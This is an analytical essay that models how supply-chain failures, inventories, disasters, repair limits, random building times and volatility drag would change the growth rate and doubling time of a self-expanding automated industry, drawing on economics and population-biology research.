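Suppose that a factory needs n inputs, that each is available a share a of the time, and that shortages of different inputs occur independently. If the factory keeps no stocks, it runs only when it has all the inputs at once, so its availability is

A = a^n.

With ten inputs that are each available 99% of the time, the factory runs 90% of the time, but with a hundred it runs only 37% of the time. If this were true of every factory and idle equipment lost 7% of its value a year, the baseline doubling time would rise from 1.17 to 1.32 years with ten inputs and to 4.0 years with a hundred. With about 223 inputs, factories would run just enough to replace worn-out equipment, and growth would stop (own calculations).

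This arithmetic is too pessimistic for real factories. An Airbus A380 has millions of parts from more than a thousand companies, according to *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022). By this arithmetic, if each company had delivered 99% of the time and Airbus had kept no buffers, final assembly would have run for about 23 minutes a year (own calculation).

Stocks explain part of the difference. Suppose that the lengths of shortages are exponentially distributed with a mean of three days, and that the factory always refills its stocks before the next shortage. A week's stock of each of the hundred inputs would raise availability from 37% to 91%, and two weeks' stock would raise it to 99%. A second supplier for each input would also raise it to 99% if the two suppliers failed independently, because both would be out of action only 0.01% of the time (0.9999^100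 ≈ 0.99; own calculations).

How much the shortages slow the factory depends heavily on whether they are independent. If a single power cut causes all hundred shortages at once, the factory runs 99% of the time even without buffers, but a second supplier on the same grid does not help.

### Second suppliers that need suppliers of their own

The second supplier solves the problem only if suppliers themselves can always produce. In Elliott and colleagues' model they often can't, because they need working suppliers too. Each firm needs n different inputs and has s possible suppliers for each of them. A supply link, meaning the connection between a firm and one supplier, works with probability x. A strike, a lost shipment or a misunderstood order can break it. If a share r of suppliers can produce, the share of their customers that can produce is

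(1 − (1 − x·r)^s)^n.

A single supplier is useful only if it can produce and its link works, which has probability x·r. All s suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − x·r)^s, so the firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − x·r)^s. The firm needs all n inputs, so the formula raises this probability to the power n. The calculation starts with firms that buy only standard goods and can always produce, then moves along the supply chain one layer at a time, using each layer's result as the r for the next. In a very long chain, the share of firms that can produce settles at a value that the formula leaves unchanged.

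In one of Elliott and colleagues' examples, each firm needs two inputs and has four suppliers for each, and each supply link works 55% of the time. In the first layer of the supply chain, 92% of firms can produce. The share falls to 88% in the second layer and 87% in the third, and eventually settles at 84% (own calculation from their formula). Having four suppliers for each input therefore protects most firms, but if links worked less than 52% of the time, the share would fall to zero in a long enough chain.

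The collapse is easier to follow when each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each. The table applies the formula to a very long chain and converts the result into a doubling time (own calculations). The conversion assumes that output is proportional to the share of firms that can produce and that idle equipment loses 7% of its value a year.

| Links that work | Firms that can produce | Doubling time in years |
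|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 1.18 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.22 |
| 85% | 86% | 1.39 |
| 84.4% (threshold) | 79% | 1.54 |
| 84% | none | no growth |

Lowering the reliability of links from 95% to 85% lengthens the doubling time by about two and a half months, but lowering it to 84% stops production altogether. Above this threshold, having a second supplier for each input makes up for the failures that each layer inherits from the one before. Below it, each layer has slightly fewer working firms than the last, so both suppliers of an input fail at once more often, and the decline speeds up.

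The chain has to be long for this to happen. With links that work 84% of the time, 83% of firms can still produce after ten layers and 68% after forty, but only 24% after fifty. A much shorter chain is enough if each firm needs many inputs. If every firm is like the earlier factory, with a hundred inputs and two suppliers for each, and links work 99% of the time, then 99% of firms can produce in the first layer, 96% in the second, 79% in the third and 1% in the fourth. So a second supplier for each input, which seemed to solve the problem, is not enough when the suppliers also need a hundred inputs each. A third would raise the share to 99.99%, however long the chain (own calculations).

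Stoppages spread quickly through a self-expanding industry only by way of things that factories use up all the time, such as electricity, materials and spare parts. The industry's supply chains seem endless, because chip plants need robots and robots need chips, but the robots already in a chip plant can keep working when the robot plant stops. The stoppage only prevents the chip plant from replacing them or expanding. Stocks also keep a stoppage from spreading until they run out.

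A severe disaster could cause a collapse even if supply links stayed reliable. Suppose that whether a firm can produce this month depends on whether its suppliers could produce last month, and that no firm keeps stocks. If each firm needs two inputs, has two suppliers for each, and each link works 90% of the time, 97% of firms normally produce. If a disaster left fewer than 54% of firms working, the number would keep falling, even though the surviving plants were undamaged. With three suppliers for each input, the threshold would be 20% (own calculations, which go beyond Elliott and colleagues' model).

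### Whether industry would operate near the threshold

A threshold at 84% is harmless if links work 99% of the time, so Elliott and colleagues ask how much firms would spend on reliable links. They find that a single planner would never choose a level of reliability near the threshold, because a little more spending there brings a very large gain. But separate firms may end up there under a wide range of conditions. Each firm pays the full cost of its own links, while part of the benefit goes to its customers and their customers, so all the firms spend too little.

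Even close to the threshold, independent failures do not make total output swing in this model, because they average out across so many firms. Output collapses only if links become less reliable everywhere at once, though a slight drop in reliability can be enough. Slower commercial courts, tighter credit or an epidemic might cause such a drop.

Fast growth could have a similar effect. At the baseline growth rate, more than half of all capacity is less than 14 months old (own calculation), so a large share of links would connect firms with little experience of each other. An industry under one owner could respond as the planner does and spend more on reliability, but competing owners might not.

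Standard parts would also help, because firms could buy from any supplier that was producing. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) consider this case in an earlier version of their paper, and the sudden collapse disappears. With two inputs, two suppliers for each and links that work 84% of the time, 95% of firms would produce instead of none (own calculation). The sudden collapse also disappears if only one of each firm's inputs is at risk, although output can still decline gradually to zero.

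Specialised inputs are therefore the main danger, and an automated industry would have some. Elliott and colleagues mention that two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998 shut down 26 assembly plants. In their model, a product at its threshold also puts at risk every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly. If a group of products all depend on one another, either all or none are at the threshold. Steel, machine tools, chips, robots and electricity would form such a group, so one badly organised sector could endanger the whole industry.

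According to Elliott and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi model firms that each rely on one custom supplier, which may fail. Without a second supplier, failures accumulate along the chain. If each firm needs one such input and each link works 99% of the time, only 37% of firms a hundred layers along the chain can produce (own calculation).

### Stocks that run too low

Elliott and colleagues' model has no stocks that firms use up and refill, but such stocks are central to the model in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026). Each firm's productivity varies at random, independently of the others. Firms need every one of their inputs, and those inputs spoil. When a firm produces too little, its customers draw on their stocks, and if those run out, the customers produce too little as well.

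Total output fluctuates around a stable level when stocks are above a critical level, which depends on the size of productivity swings. With smaller stocks, a large economy almost certainly collapses eventually, even if no shock hits many firms at once. As stocks fall towards the critical level, total output fluctuates far more than the firms' own fluctuations would suggest. In the simulations, no amount of stock appears to prevent collapse once productivity swings exceed a certain size.

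This claim is stronger than Elliott and colleagues' because independent failures are enough to bring the economy down. Martin and colleagues argue that competition would push firms towards the critical level because stocks cost money, but they do not model those costs. The danger disappears if firms have enough alternative suppliers and can switch to them before a shortage spreads.

The model economy has a stable normal level of output and does not grow. In a growing industry, stocks have to grow too. At the baseline growth rate, a stock that covers four weeks of production today covers only 2.2 weeks a year later unless the firm adds to it (own calculation). A firm that based its stocks on last year's needs could fall below the critical level even if it used none of them.

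However, fast growth leaves less time for a collapse to occur. Just below the critical level, the model economy can run for a long time before it fails. If a collapse came after twenty years, the baseline industry would by then have grown to more than 100,000 times its original size (own calculation). The model also assumes that inputs spoil. This is too pessimistic for steel or bearings but suits electricity, which is hard to store in large amounts.

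### Disasters that arrive faster than repairs

The seven-month recovery from a 30% loss assumes that all output can go into rebuilding. Hallegatte and Hourcade (2006), in *Why economic dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, argue that real economies cannot do this, because money takes time to reach those who need it and builders are organised for a normal year's work. After its 2002 floods, Germany spread €10 billion of repairs over more than three years, although the sum was small compared with the country's total investment. After the 1999 storms, France had too few roofers, and rebuilding took several years.

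Hallegatte and Hourcade therefore add a cap on repair spending to a model of the European economy. Their best guess for the cap is 5% of all investment, or about 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. With this cap, the model roughly reproduces the two years that Turkey needed to rebuild after the 1999 Marmara earthquake, the only disaster they test it against.

The cap hardly matters for small disasters but greatly increases losses from large ones. In the model, a disaster that destroys capital worth 5% of GDP causes production losses of about 4.3% of GDP without a cap. The losses rise to 7.9% with a cap of 5% and to 22% with a cap of 1%.

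Hallegatte and Hourcade model increases of up to sixfold in both the frequency of extreme weather and the average damage. Losses remain moderate until the next disaster regularly arrives before the economy has repaired the last one. Beyond that threshold, losses rise sharply and the economy remains in what they call "perpetual reconstruction". They suggest that this may help explain why some poor countries that suffer repeated disasters fail to develop. Europe was far from the threshold, with average direct damage of only about 0.05% of GDP a year.

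Much of this effect would disappear in an automated industry. The model limits the number of workers, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and new factories are a poor substitute for repairing damaged ones. An automated industry is not short of workers, so a new machine can add as much output as a repaired one. If output is proportional to working equipment and investment is a fixed share of output, Hallegatte and Hourcade's equations give the same growth with or without the cap on repairs, because investment that cannot go into repairs goes into new plants (own derivation).

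The cap matters again if new plants cannot replace what the disaster destroyed. For example, the damage might include parts of a power grid that every plant needs, so that the whole industry can expand only as fast as repairs proceed. At the baseline rate and with wear of 7%, the industry's yearly output is worth 66% of its equipment. If only 5% of output can go into repairs, they restore about 3.3% of the working equipment a year, and a 30% loss takes about 11 years to repair instead of seven months. If such losses came more often than once every 11 years, the industry would never finish repairing and growth would stop (own calculations).

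For this to happen, catastrophes would have to be much more frequent than Pindyck and Wang estimate. At their rate of 1.5% a year, the industry would spend about 16% of its time repairing, and its doubling time would be 1.40 years. Growth would stop only if 30% losses were about six times as frequent (own calculations).

A cap as low as 5% also seems unlikely for most equipment. Hallegatte and Hourcade chose it for an economy that invests about a fifth of its output and has a limited number of builders. An industry that reinvests everything has more machines for building than anything else. If half of its output could go into repairs, it would recover from a 30% loss in 13 months (own calculation). The low cap is more plausible for a few specialised products, such as large transformers or the machines that make chips, if only a handful of plants can build them.

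### Stagnation before growth takes off

An economy can stagnate for a long time even if its long-run growth rate is positive, because random shocks may outweigh growth for years, as Ermoliev and colleagues point out. How long this lasts depends on how large the shocks are compared with growth. For example, an economy that grows at 2.5% a year and faces a 1.5% yearly risk of losing 30% of its capital has a 14% chance of being smaller after ten years than at the start, since a single loss outweighs ten years of growth. The baseline industry would have to suffer 17 such losses in ten years to end up smaller (own calculations).

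The baseline industry would stagnate in this way only if disasters were extremely common. Even if 30% losses struck once a year on average, its long-run growth rate would be 0.23 a year, or a doubling time of about three years. However, there would be an 18% chance that it was smaller after three years than at the start (own calculations), and someone who observed only those years might then conclude that it could not grow.

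In the traps that Ermoliev and colleagues describe, losses rise with the size of the economy until they cancel its growth. With outside help, an economy can get far enough past one trap to expand again until it reaches the next. They give the example of a dam that encourages building in flood-prone places, which makes the damage worse if the dam fails.

The baseline industry could reach such a trap quickly. Suppose that disruptions that each destroy 30% of the industry initially have a 1.5% chance of happening each year, and become more frequent in proportion to the industry's size. Losses would cancel growth at about 110 times the original size. After eight years, the industry would be roughly half that size, while an undisturbed one would be 112 times its original size (own calculations). This is a severe assumption. Twice as many factories may have twice as many fires, but each fire destroys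 half as large a share of the industry, so the share lost each year stays the same. A trap forms only if that share rises, for instance because all the factories rely on the same faulty design.

Growth may also slow because people choose to slow it. *Escaping Damocles' Sword* (Brausmann and Bretschger, 2024) models an economy in which growth adds to greenhouse gas emissions, which make climate disasters more destructive. When the disasters are severe, the best policy in the model cuts the growth rate to a third and spends almost six times as much on reducing emissions. The same cut would lengthen the baseline doubling time from 14 months to 3.5 years (own calculation). The size of the cut depends on the model's assumptions about climate damage and attitudes to risk, so it is not an estimate for automated industry. But owners who believed that faster growth brought worse disasters would have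 a similar reason to hold back, even if their factories could grow faster.

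## The view that growth can hold steady or rise under disruption

In some economic models, people respond to the threat of disasters by saving more, and the extra investment speeds up growth. Disasters may also clear away old equipment and make room for better equipment. Irregular building times can also help a population of factories multiply faster. Researchers developed these arguments for ordinary economies and for living cells. An industry that reinvests all its output is a harder test for them because it already grows as fast as its technology allows.

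### Saving more out of fear

People who learn that a disaster may destroy part of their wealth have a reason to save more, because they may be poorer later, and a reason to save less, because the disaster may destroy what they save. Which reason is stronger depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people move consumption between the present and the future when the return on saving changes. Saving rises if this elasticity is below one, falls if it is above one, and stays the same if it is exactly one.

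Akao and Sakamoto (2013), in *A Theory of Disasters and Long-run Growth*, derive this condition for an economy with physical capital and human capital, meaning people's skills. In their model, rare disasters on the scale of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake destroy the same share of both. With an elasticity below one, more frequent or more destructive disasters raise the growth rate between disasters, because people consume less and invest more in education. Each disaster still shrinks the economy, and growth resumes from the lower level. The condition for raising average growth, including these losses, is much stricter. When rare disasters each destroy 30% of all capital, long-run growth rises only if the elasticity is below about a third (own calculation from their formula).

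Douenne, in *Disaster risks, disaster strikes, and economic growth*, separates the risk of a disaster, which changes how much people save, from the strike, which destroys capital. In the simplest version of the model, the risk changes yearly growth by

(1 − ε) × k × ((1 − loss)^(1−γ) − 1)/(γ − 1).

Here ε is the elasticity, k is the number of disasters a year, and γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. The elasticity determines the term's sign, and a higher γ increases its size. With the 1.5% yearly chance of a 30% loss that Pindyck and Wang estimated, ε at 0.5 and γ at 3, the extra saving adds 0.0039 to the growth rate and the disasters subtract 0.0054, so saving offsets nearly three-quarters of the loss (own calculation).

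Douenne sets the model's parameters to match natural disasters in American counties. Each county has a 3% chance of a severe disaster each year, which destroys 5.2% of its capital, a figure based on the fall in house prices afterwards. For disasters of this size, saving could outweigh the losses only if people disliked risk and uneven consumption far more than economists think plausible. Saving can outweigh the losses under less extreme preferences if disasters are rarer and larger. With γ at 4, growth rises if the elasticity is below 0.27 for losses of 15%, or below 0.64 for losses of 40%. Economists disagree about whether the true elasticity is above or below one, but Douenne thinks saving is unlikely to outweigh the losses.

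Even these thresholds are generous, because Douenne measures growth by its expected value, which leaves out volatility drag. If nobody spends on protection, the threshold for 40% losses is 0.67 by that measure but 0.58 for the typical path (own calculations). Protection also makes extra saving less likely, because people who build dykes or strengthen buildings pay for the work partly by investing less.

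The baseline industry has no consumption to cut, so its saving cannot rise, and every dollar it spent on protection would be a dollar less for new factories. The argument applies only if the owners consume part of the output, as they do in the Ramsey model that Binder uses. With a discount rate of 0.1 and η at 1.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of two-thirds, the owners reinvest about 55% of output and growth is 0.327 a year. If they also face Pindyck and Wang's catastrophes and γ is 3, they raise their saving by less than half a percentage point. This offsets about half of the loss, and long-run growth falls to 0.324 (own calculations).

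People who expect to survive a disaster but be poorer afterwards have a reason to save, while people who fear they won't survive discount the future more and save less. Which fear is more realistic depends on the disaster. Flood victims need savings to live on afterwards, but a nuclear war may leave nobody alive to use them. In neither case could saving push growth above the baseline rate.

### Better equipment after the damage

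Skidmore and Toya (2002), in *Do Natural Disasters Promote Long-Run Growth?*, compared 89 countries from 1960 to 1990 and found that those with more frequent climatic disasters, such as storms and floods, tended to grow faster. These countries also accumulated more human capital and had larger gains in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. Skidmore and Toya suggest that disasters push firms to adopt new technology, since a factory that burns down may reopen with newer machines, and that the risk to buildings and machines makes education a relatively better investment.

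Countries with many storms differ from those with few in other ways that affect growth, which weakens comparisons between them. *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) instead compares each country's own growth before and after each storm. It uses weather records to reconstruct every country's exposure to about 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008. Chance largely determines where a cyclone goes in a given year, so a change in growth afterwards was probably caused by the storm.

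Hsiang and Jina found that growth slowed for about fifteen years after a cyclone and did not rebound within twenty. Each extra metre per second of wind, averaged over the country and the year, lowered income per head by 0.37% two decades later. A cyclone at the 90th percentile lowered it by 7.4%, which cancelled 3.7 years of average development, and one at the 99th percentile lowered it by 14.9%. Rich and poor countries had similar losses, although countries with long experience of cyclones lost less. Hsiang and Jina conclude that their data are inconsistent with the idea that disasters stimulate growth.

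Studies of other disasters also find harm, at least at first. *Naturally Negative* finds that the worst 5% of disaster years reduce growth by at least 0.45 percentage points. It uses physical measurements of disasters because damage records may be more complete in some economies than in others. *The Growth Effects of Natural Disasters*, which covers 196 countries from 1970 to 2023, estimates that storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves initially reduce growth by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points on average.

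The positive and negative findings can both be right. Bakkensen and Barrage (2019) examine why estimates of the effects of cyclones range from gains to very large losses. According to Douenne's summary of an earlier version of their work, comparisons between countries measure the effect of living with risk, while studies that follow one country over time measure the effect of being struck. A country on a cyclone coast might save more every year and still be set back by each storm. But if the effect of extra saving is as small as Douenne calculates, it cannot explain all of Skidmore and Toya's result. Either education and new technology account for the rest, or the countries differ in some way that the comparison did not account for.

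Insurance may explain some of the variation. *Natural Disasters and Growth* (Manuelli and Vizcaino, 2021) cites evidence that uninsured losses reduce growth, while insured losses have no significant effect on it. A payout lets a damaged region rebuild with resources from elsewhere. A single factory or country could benefit this way, but an automated industry that spanned the world would have to rebuild from its own output.

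The argument that disasters help by replacing old equipment with better equipment is weakest in a fast-growing industry, because little of its equipment is old. If wear is 7% a year and affects all ages equally, the oldest 30% of the baseline industry's equipment is anything built more than 22 months ago. In an economy growing at 2.5% a year, the cutoff is about 13 years (own calculations). In the baseline industry, even a disaster that destroyed only the oldest machines would therefore destroy some that were nearly new.

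A disaster also doesn't let the industry build more new machines. The industry was already using all its output to build the latest designs, and after the disaster it has less output to use. As Hsiang and Jina point out, rebuilding can leave an economy better off only if firms were failing to upgrade efficiently beforehand. A well-run industry would keep an old machine only while it earned more than its running costs, so it wouldn't need a disaster to make it upgrade. Some owners do put off upgrades, perhaps because they are reluctant to stop a working production line, but this habit is less likely to persist if AI systems manage the factories.

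Lessons from a disaster are a more promising source of gains, because a better design can be used in every later factory. If investigating a 30% loss led to a design that raised the growth rate by 10%, the industry would catch up with its undisturbed path in six years. With a 1% increase, catching up would take 60 years (own calculations). The industry would do better still if it found the same design by testing a few machines to destruction.

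In Akao and Sakamoto's model, frequent, regular disasters that destroy only physical capital leave the long-run growth rate unchanged, because growth comes from education, which needs no machines. Disasters that harm people do slow growth. Automated industry grows through machines that make machines, so damage to those machines, rather than harm to people, would slow its growth. The nearest equivalent to the disasters that leave growth unchanged would be damage to plants that make only consumer goods, which the rest of the industry does not need in order to expand.

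Hsiang and Jina's results don't directly apply to self-expanding industry either. One reason they consider for the lack of a rebound is that people spend money on replacing their homes instead of investing it. An industry that reinvests everything doesn't divert money this way. If the baseline industry lost 7.4% of its equipment and then grew at its usual rate, the delay would be about seven weeks instead of 3.7 years (own calculation).

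### Building times that vary by chance

In a simple model, every factory spends all its time building a copy of itself, and when the copy is finished, both factories start new ones. If each copy takes exactly one year, the number of factories doubles every year and the growth rate is 0.693 per year. If each copy instead takes either six months or eighteen, with equal chance and independently of the others, the industry grows faster, even though the average is still one year. Biologists know the same effect from dividing cells. Powell analysed it in 1956, and Hashimoto and colleagues did so in 2016.

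The growth rate follows from counting how many factories start a copy at any moment. Each has just come out of a building job that began T years earlier, and every such job produces two factories. If the number of starts grows at rate g, the number T years ago was e^(−gT) times today's. Twice the average of that factor must therefore equal one, so

average of e^(−gT) = 1/2.

With T always equal to one year, this gives e^(−g) = 1/2 and g = 0.693. With half a year or a year and a half, the condition is

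(e^(−0.5g) + e^(−1.5g))/2 = 1/2.

At a growth rate of 0.693, the left side is 0.53, which is too large, so g must be higher. The solution is g = 0.764, which shortens the doubling time from twelve months to just under eleven (own calculation).

Growth speeds up because a factory that finishes early gives its copy a head start, which all of that copy's descendants inherit. A slow factory delays only its own branch. Early branches soon outnumber late ones, so most factories come from lines with more quick jobs than average. A single factory followed over many jobs still averages one copy a year.

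The gain disappears if all factories share the same delay. If the weather or the steel supply makes all jobs in a round take six months, or all take eighteen, no branch gets ahead of the others. The whole industry doubles after each round, and rounds last a year on average, so long-run growth returns to 0.693 per year.

More modest variation brings a much smaller gain. If the standard deviation of building times is a fifth of their average, and the times follow a gamma distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the slow side), growth rises by only 1.4%. The effect is similarly small in the one-sector version of Binder's model, where construction delays are short compared with the doubling time. If each delay were either zero or seven months instead of always 3.5 months, growth would rise from 0.589 to 0.597 a year (own calculations). A growth estimate based on average construction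 times could therefore be slightly too low.

These comparisons keep the average time fixed, but disruptions usually raise it, because an event such as a strike delays one factory without speeding up the next. Suppose that copies normally take a year and that a disruption adds six months to half of them, at random. The average rises to fifteen months and growth falls from 0.693 to 0.562 per year. If every copy took fifteen months, growth would be 0.555, so the randomness recovers only about a twentieth of the growth lost to the longer average (own calculations).

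Complementary inputs can turn the gain into a loss, even if each part takes as long as before. Suppose a factory needs two parts to open, and each part is equally likely to take six or eighteen months. The factory opens early only if both parts come early, which happens a quarter of the time. Growth is then 0.58 a year, compared with 0.693 if both parts always took exactly a year. If each factory needed dozens of such parts, almost every factory would take eighteen months to open, and growth would fall to about 0.46 (own calculations).

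## When disruptions act like volatility drag, and what correlation does

Because of volatility drag, investors earn less over the years than their average yearly return suggests. A similar penalty for fluctuations can be subtracted from industry's growth rate when disasters destroy equipment, although it is usually small compared with the destruction itself. Subtracting it for stoppages, such as breakdowns, can easily count the same loss twice.

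### Half the variance

Suppose that an industry multiplies by a random factor each year, independently of earlier years, and that the factor has an average m and a variance σ². Write one year's factor as m(1 + e), where e is the relative deviation from the average. Its logarithm is ln m + ln(1 + e), and for small deviations

ln(1 + e) ≈ e − e²/2.

Good and bad years cancel in the first term, because e averages zero. The squares are always positive and cannot cancel, and their average is σ²/m². The long-run growth rate is therefore approximately

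ln m − σ²/(2m²).

The first term is the growth rate implied by the average factor, and the second is the volatility drag. According to *Stochasticity*, a chapter of a University of Oslo course text, Lewontin and Cohen derived this approximation in their 1969 paper on populations in varying environments. The chapter illustrates it with 10,000 simulated populations whose yearly factor has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The drag is 0.0045 a year, which lowers their growth rate by 9% (own calculation).

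Fluctuations of that size would hardly affect the baseline industry. If its yearly factor had a standard deviation of 10% of the average, the drag would be 0.005 a year, or less than 1% of its growth. The standard deviation would have to reach about 34% to slow growth by a tenth (own calculations).

The approximation can work well even when the swings are large. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives the example of a family line that triples in one generation and stays the same size in the next. The average factor m is 2 and the variance σ² is 1. The geometric average is 1.73, and the approximation m − σ²/(2m) gives 1.75.

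Frank also warns biologists against relying on the geometric average alone. Organisms compete for limited resources, so the success of one type depends on how common the others are. The same would be true of rival firms in a fixed market. This dependence matters less for the total growth of an industry that still has land, minerals and energy to expand into, which is the case the doubling-time estimates describe.

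### Rare, large losses

The approximation is much less accurate when most years are slightly good and a few are terrible. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) discusses one of Lewontin and Cohen's examples, a population that multiplies each year by 1.1 with probability 0.9 and by 0.3 with probability 0.1. The average factor is 1.02, so the expected size grows by 2% a year.

On the typical path, however, the population shrinks by 3.4% a year. The half-variance formula predicts a decline of only 0.8% a year, because it captures about half of the drag. For Frank's family line it captures 87%, although the relative variance there is more than four times as large (own calculations). So the size of the variance is a poor guide to the formula's accuracy.

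The error comes from the terms that the approximation leaves out. The full series is

ln(1 + e) = e − e²/2 + e³/3 − e⁴/4 + …

When good and bad deviations are equally large, the cubed terms cancel. In a disastrous year, e is a large negative number, so every term of the series is negative, and no equally large gain in other years offsets the loss. Industrial disasters are lopsided in this way because a fire can destroy a factory overnight, but good luck can't build one that quickly.

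Schlomann compared the two kinds of fluctuation in populations with a maximum size. When he gradually turned rare catastrophes into frequent, tiny shocks while keeping the average population the same, the average time to extinction rose by orders of magnitude. An industry with plenty of room to grow is far from extinction, but the comparison suggests that a single figure for volatility may not capture its risks.

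### Why stoppages are different

Ignoring wear, an industry that doubles every year when nothing interrupts it has a continuous growth rate of 0.693 a year. If each year has a 10% chance of being lost entirely to a stoppage, the industry runs 90% of the time on average. It also runs 90% of the time if it stops for 36.5 days every year. In both cases, the long-run growth rate is 0.9 × 0.693, or 0.624 a year, and the doubling time is 1.11 years.

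With a short stop every year, the yearly growth factor is always 1.87, so there is no variance and no volatility drag. With occasional lost years, the factor is 2 in most years and 1 in the others. A forecaster who averaged these factors would get 1.9, which implies a doubling time of 1.08 years. That average overstates the logarithmic growth rate by 0.018 a year, which is the volatility drag (own calculations).

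In this case the drag corrects an averaging error and is not an additional loss of output. It should be subtracted from 0.642, the growth rate implied by the 1.9, and never from 0.624, which has already been reduced in proportion to downtime. Subtracting 0.018 for volatility from 0.624 would count part of the stoppages twice and give a doubling time of 1.14 years (own calculation).

*Extinction and Exponential Growth in Random Environments* (Keiding, 1974) gives the general rule that when the continuous growth rate itself varies, a population's long-run prospects depend on the ordinary average of that rate. Keiding credits Lewontin and Cohen, among others, with the remark that "the discrepancy between the arithmetic and logarithmic mean disappears". The formula for pauses, A·g − (1 − A)·d, is such an average, so it needs no extra term for volatility.

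A single decade can still turn out very differently in the two versions. With a short stop every year, the industry always grows 512-fold in ten years. With random lost years, it has a 35% chance of losing none and growing 1,024-fold, and a 26% chance of losing at least two and growing 256-fold or less. Mean growth in the random version is 613-fold (own calculations).

For an industry that doubles yearly, losing a year to a stoppage is equivalent to losing half its machines. Stoppages and damage seem to follow different rules because people measure them in different units. Engineers record stoppages in hours, which add up as logarithms do, while insurers record damage as a share of value, which must be converted to logarithms before averaging.

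### The average loss and the cost of compounding

For destructive losses, the drag is a real part of the correction, and it is possible to separate it from the rest. Suppose that k disasters a year each destroy a fraction f of the stock. The average over all possible histories grows at g − kf, while the typical path grows at g + k·ln(1 − f). The reduction on the typical path is k times

−ln(1 − f) = f + f²/2 + f³/3 + …

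The first term is the average loss. The remaining terms are volatility drag, the extra loss from compounding. The half-variance formula includes only one of them, f²/2. The table shows how many months one disaster sets back the baseline industry (own calculations).

| Share destroyed | Total delay | From the average loss | From compounding | Half-variance estimate of compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
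| 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 7.3 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 46.8 | 18.3 | 28.5 | 8.2 |
| 99% | 93.7 | 20.1 | 73.5 | 10.0 |

For a 30% loss, more than four-fifths of the delay comes from the average loss. The rest comes from compounding, which adds only about 15 hours to the doubling time at Pindyck and Wang's catastrophe rate of 1.5% a year. Compounding dominates only when a disaster destroys nearly everything. Raising the loss from 90% to 99% barely changes the average loss but doubles the total delay, because the surviving industry has to grow tenfold to reach the size it would have had after the smaller disaster.

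At the extreme, a policy that maximises average growth can make ruin certain. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) describes bacteria that can either grow or lie dormant. Growing cells double in each generation unless an antibiotic arrives and kills them all. Dormant cells survive the antibiotic but do not multiply. If the probability p that the antibiotic arrives in a given generation is below one half, long-run growth is fastest when a fraction 2p of the cells is dormant.

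If p is 5%, a population in which every cell grows has the highest average factor, 1.9 per generation, but the first dose of antibiotic wipes it out. Keeping a tenth of the cells dormant lowers the average factor to 1.81, but the population survives and doubles every 1.4 generations in the long run (own calculations). An industry that faced a similar risk of total destruction would have the same reason to keep some machines idle in safe storage. For disasters that destroy 30%, the case for such a reserve is weak because there is little drag to avoid.

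### Sites that can replace one another

A bird deciding how many nests to spread its eggs across faces a choice much like that of a firm deciding how many plants to build. In an example that Sober takes from the biologist Gillespie, each nest has a 10% chance of escaping predators. A bird that lays ten eggs in one nest loses them all 90% of the time. If it lays five in each of two nests, it loses them all 81% of the time. On average one egg survives in both cases, but the variance is half as large with two nests (own calculation).

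This works only if predators find the nests independently. Suppose that an industry has N sites of equal size, that each site's growth has variance σ², and that any two sites have a correlation r, which is 0 if their disruptions are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

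Adding sites shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand sites vary about as much as ten independent ones. Frank expresses this limit as an effective number of independent units, 1/r.

Whether lower variance speeds up growth depends on what the sites do with their output. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, model living things that grow by random amounts, then pool what they have and divide it equally. Let μ be the growth rate of the average path. Alone, each grows at μ − σ²/2 in the long run. In a group of N that shares after every step, each grows at

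μ − σ²/(2N).

The gain arises because sharing keeps a member that has had bad luck from falling behind, so its next good year starts from a larger base. No member has to become more productive. If sites have correlation r, then 1/N becomes r + (1 − r)/N (own derivation). The model leaves out the shipping of machines or materials between sites, which a real industry would need in order to share.

The industry that doubles every year when nothing stops it now consists of many sites, each with a 10% chance of standing idle for the whole year. Working sites reinvest in themselves, and all sites share their capital equally at the end of the year. If the stoppages are independent, the industry grows by a factor of 1.9 every year and doubles in 1.08 years. If all sites stop together, it doubles in 1.11 years. Two independent sites are enough to reduce the doubling time to 1.09 years (own calculations).

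So for interchangeable sites, correlation adds at most about eleven days to the doubling time in this example. That difference depends on the working sites keeping their new machines during the year. If they sent a tenth of the new machines to idle sites, those machines would stand idle too, and the doubling time would return to 1.11 years. The difference also disappears if each site's stoppages last a day instead of a year, because a site that is working today is then no more likely than any other to be working tomorrow.

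Regular sharing also matters less than one might expect from the formula when there are many sites and the period is short. A thousand independent sites that never shared would still grow about 613-fold in total over ten years, give or take 2% (own calculation). In this example, the benefit of sharing would take centuries to appear, as a few lucky sites came to hold most of the capital.

When the fluctuations are much larger, sharing can turn decline into growth. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (Schweitzer, 2019) describes a model economy in which each person's wealth multiplies by 1.5 per step on average but by only two-thirds on the typical path. Without redistribution, everyone's wealth eventually dwindles away. A government that taxes wealth and redistributes it equally can make total wealth grow instead, unless administration uses up too much of the revenue. The baseline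 industry is very different, because its typical site would grow quickly even without sharing.

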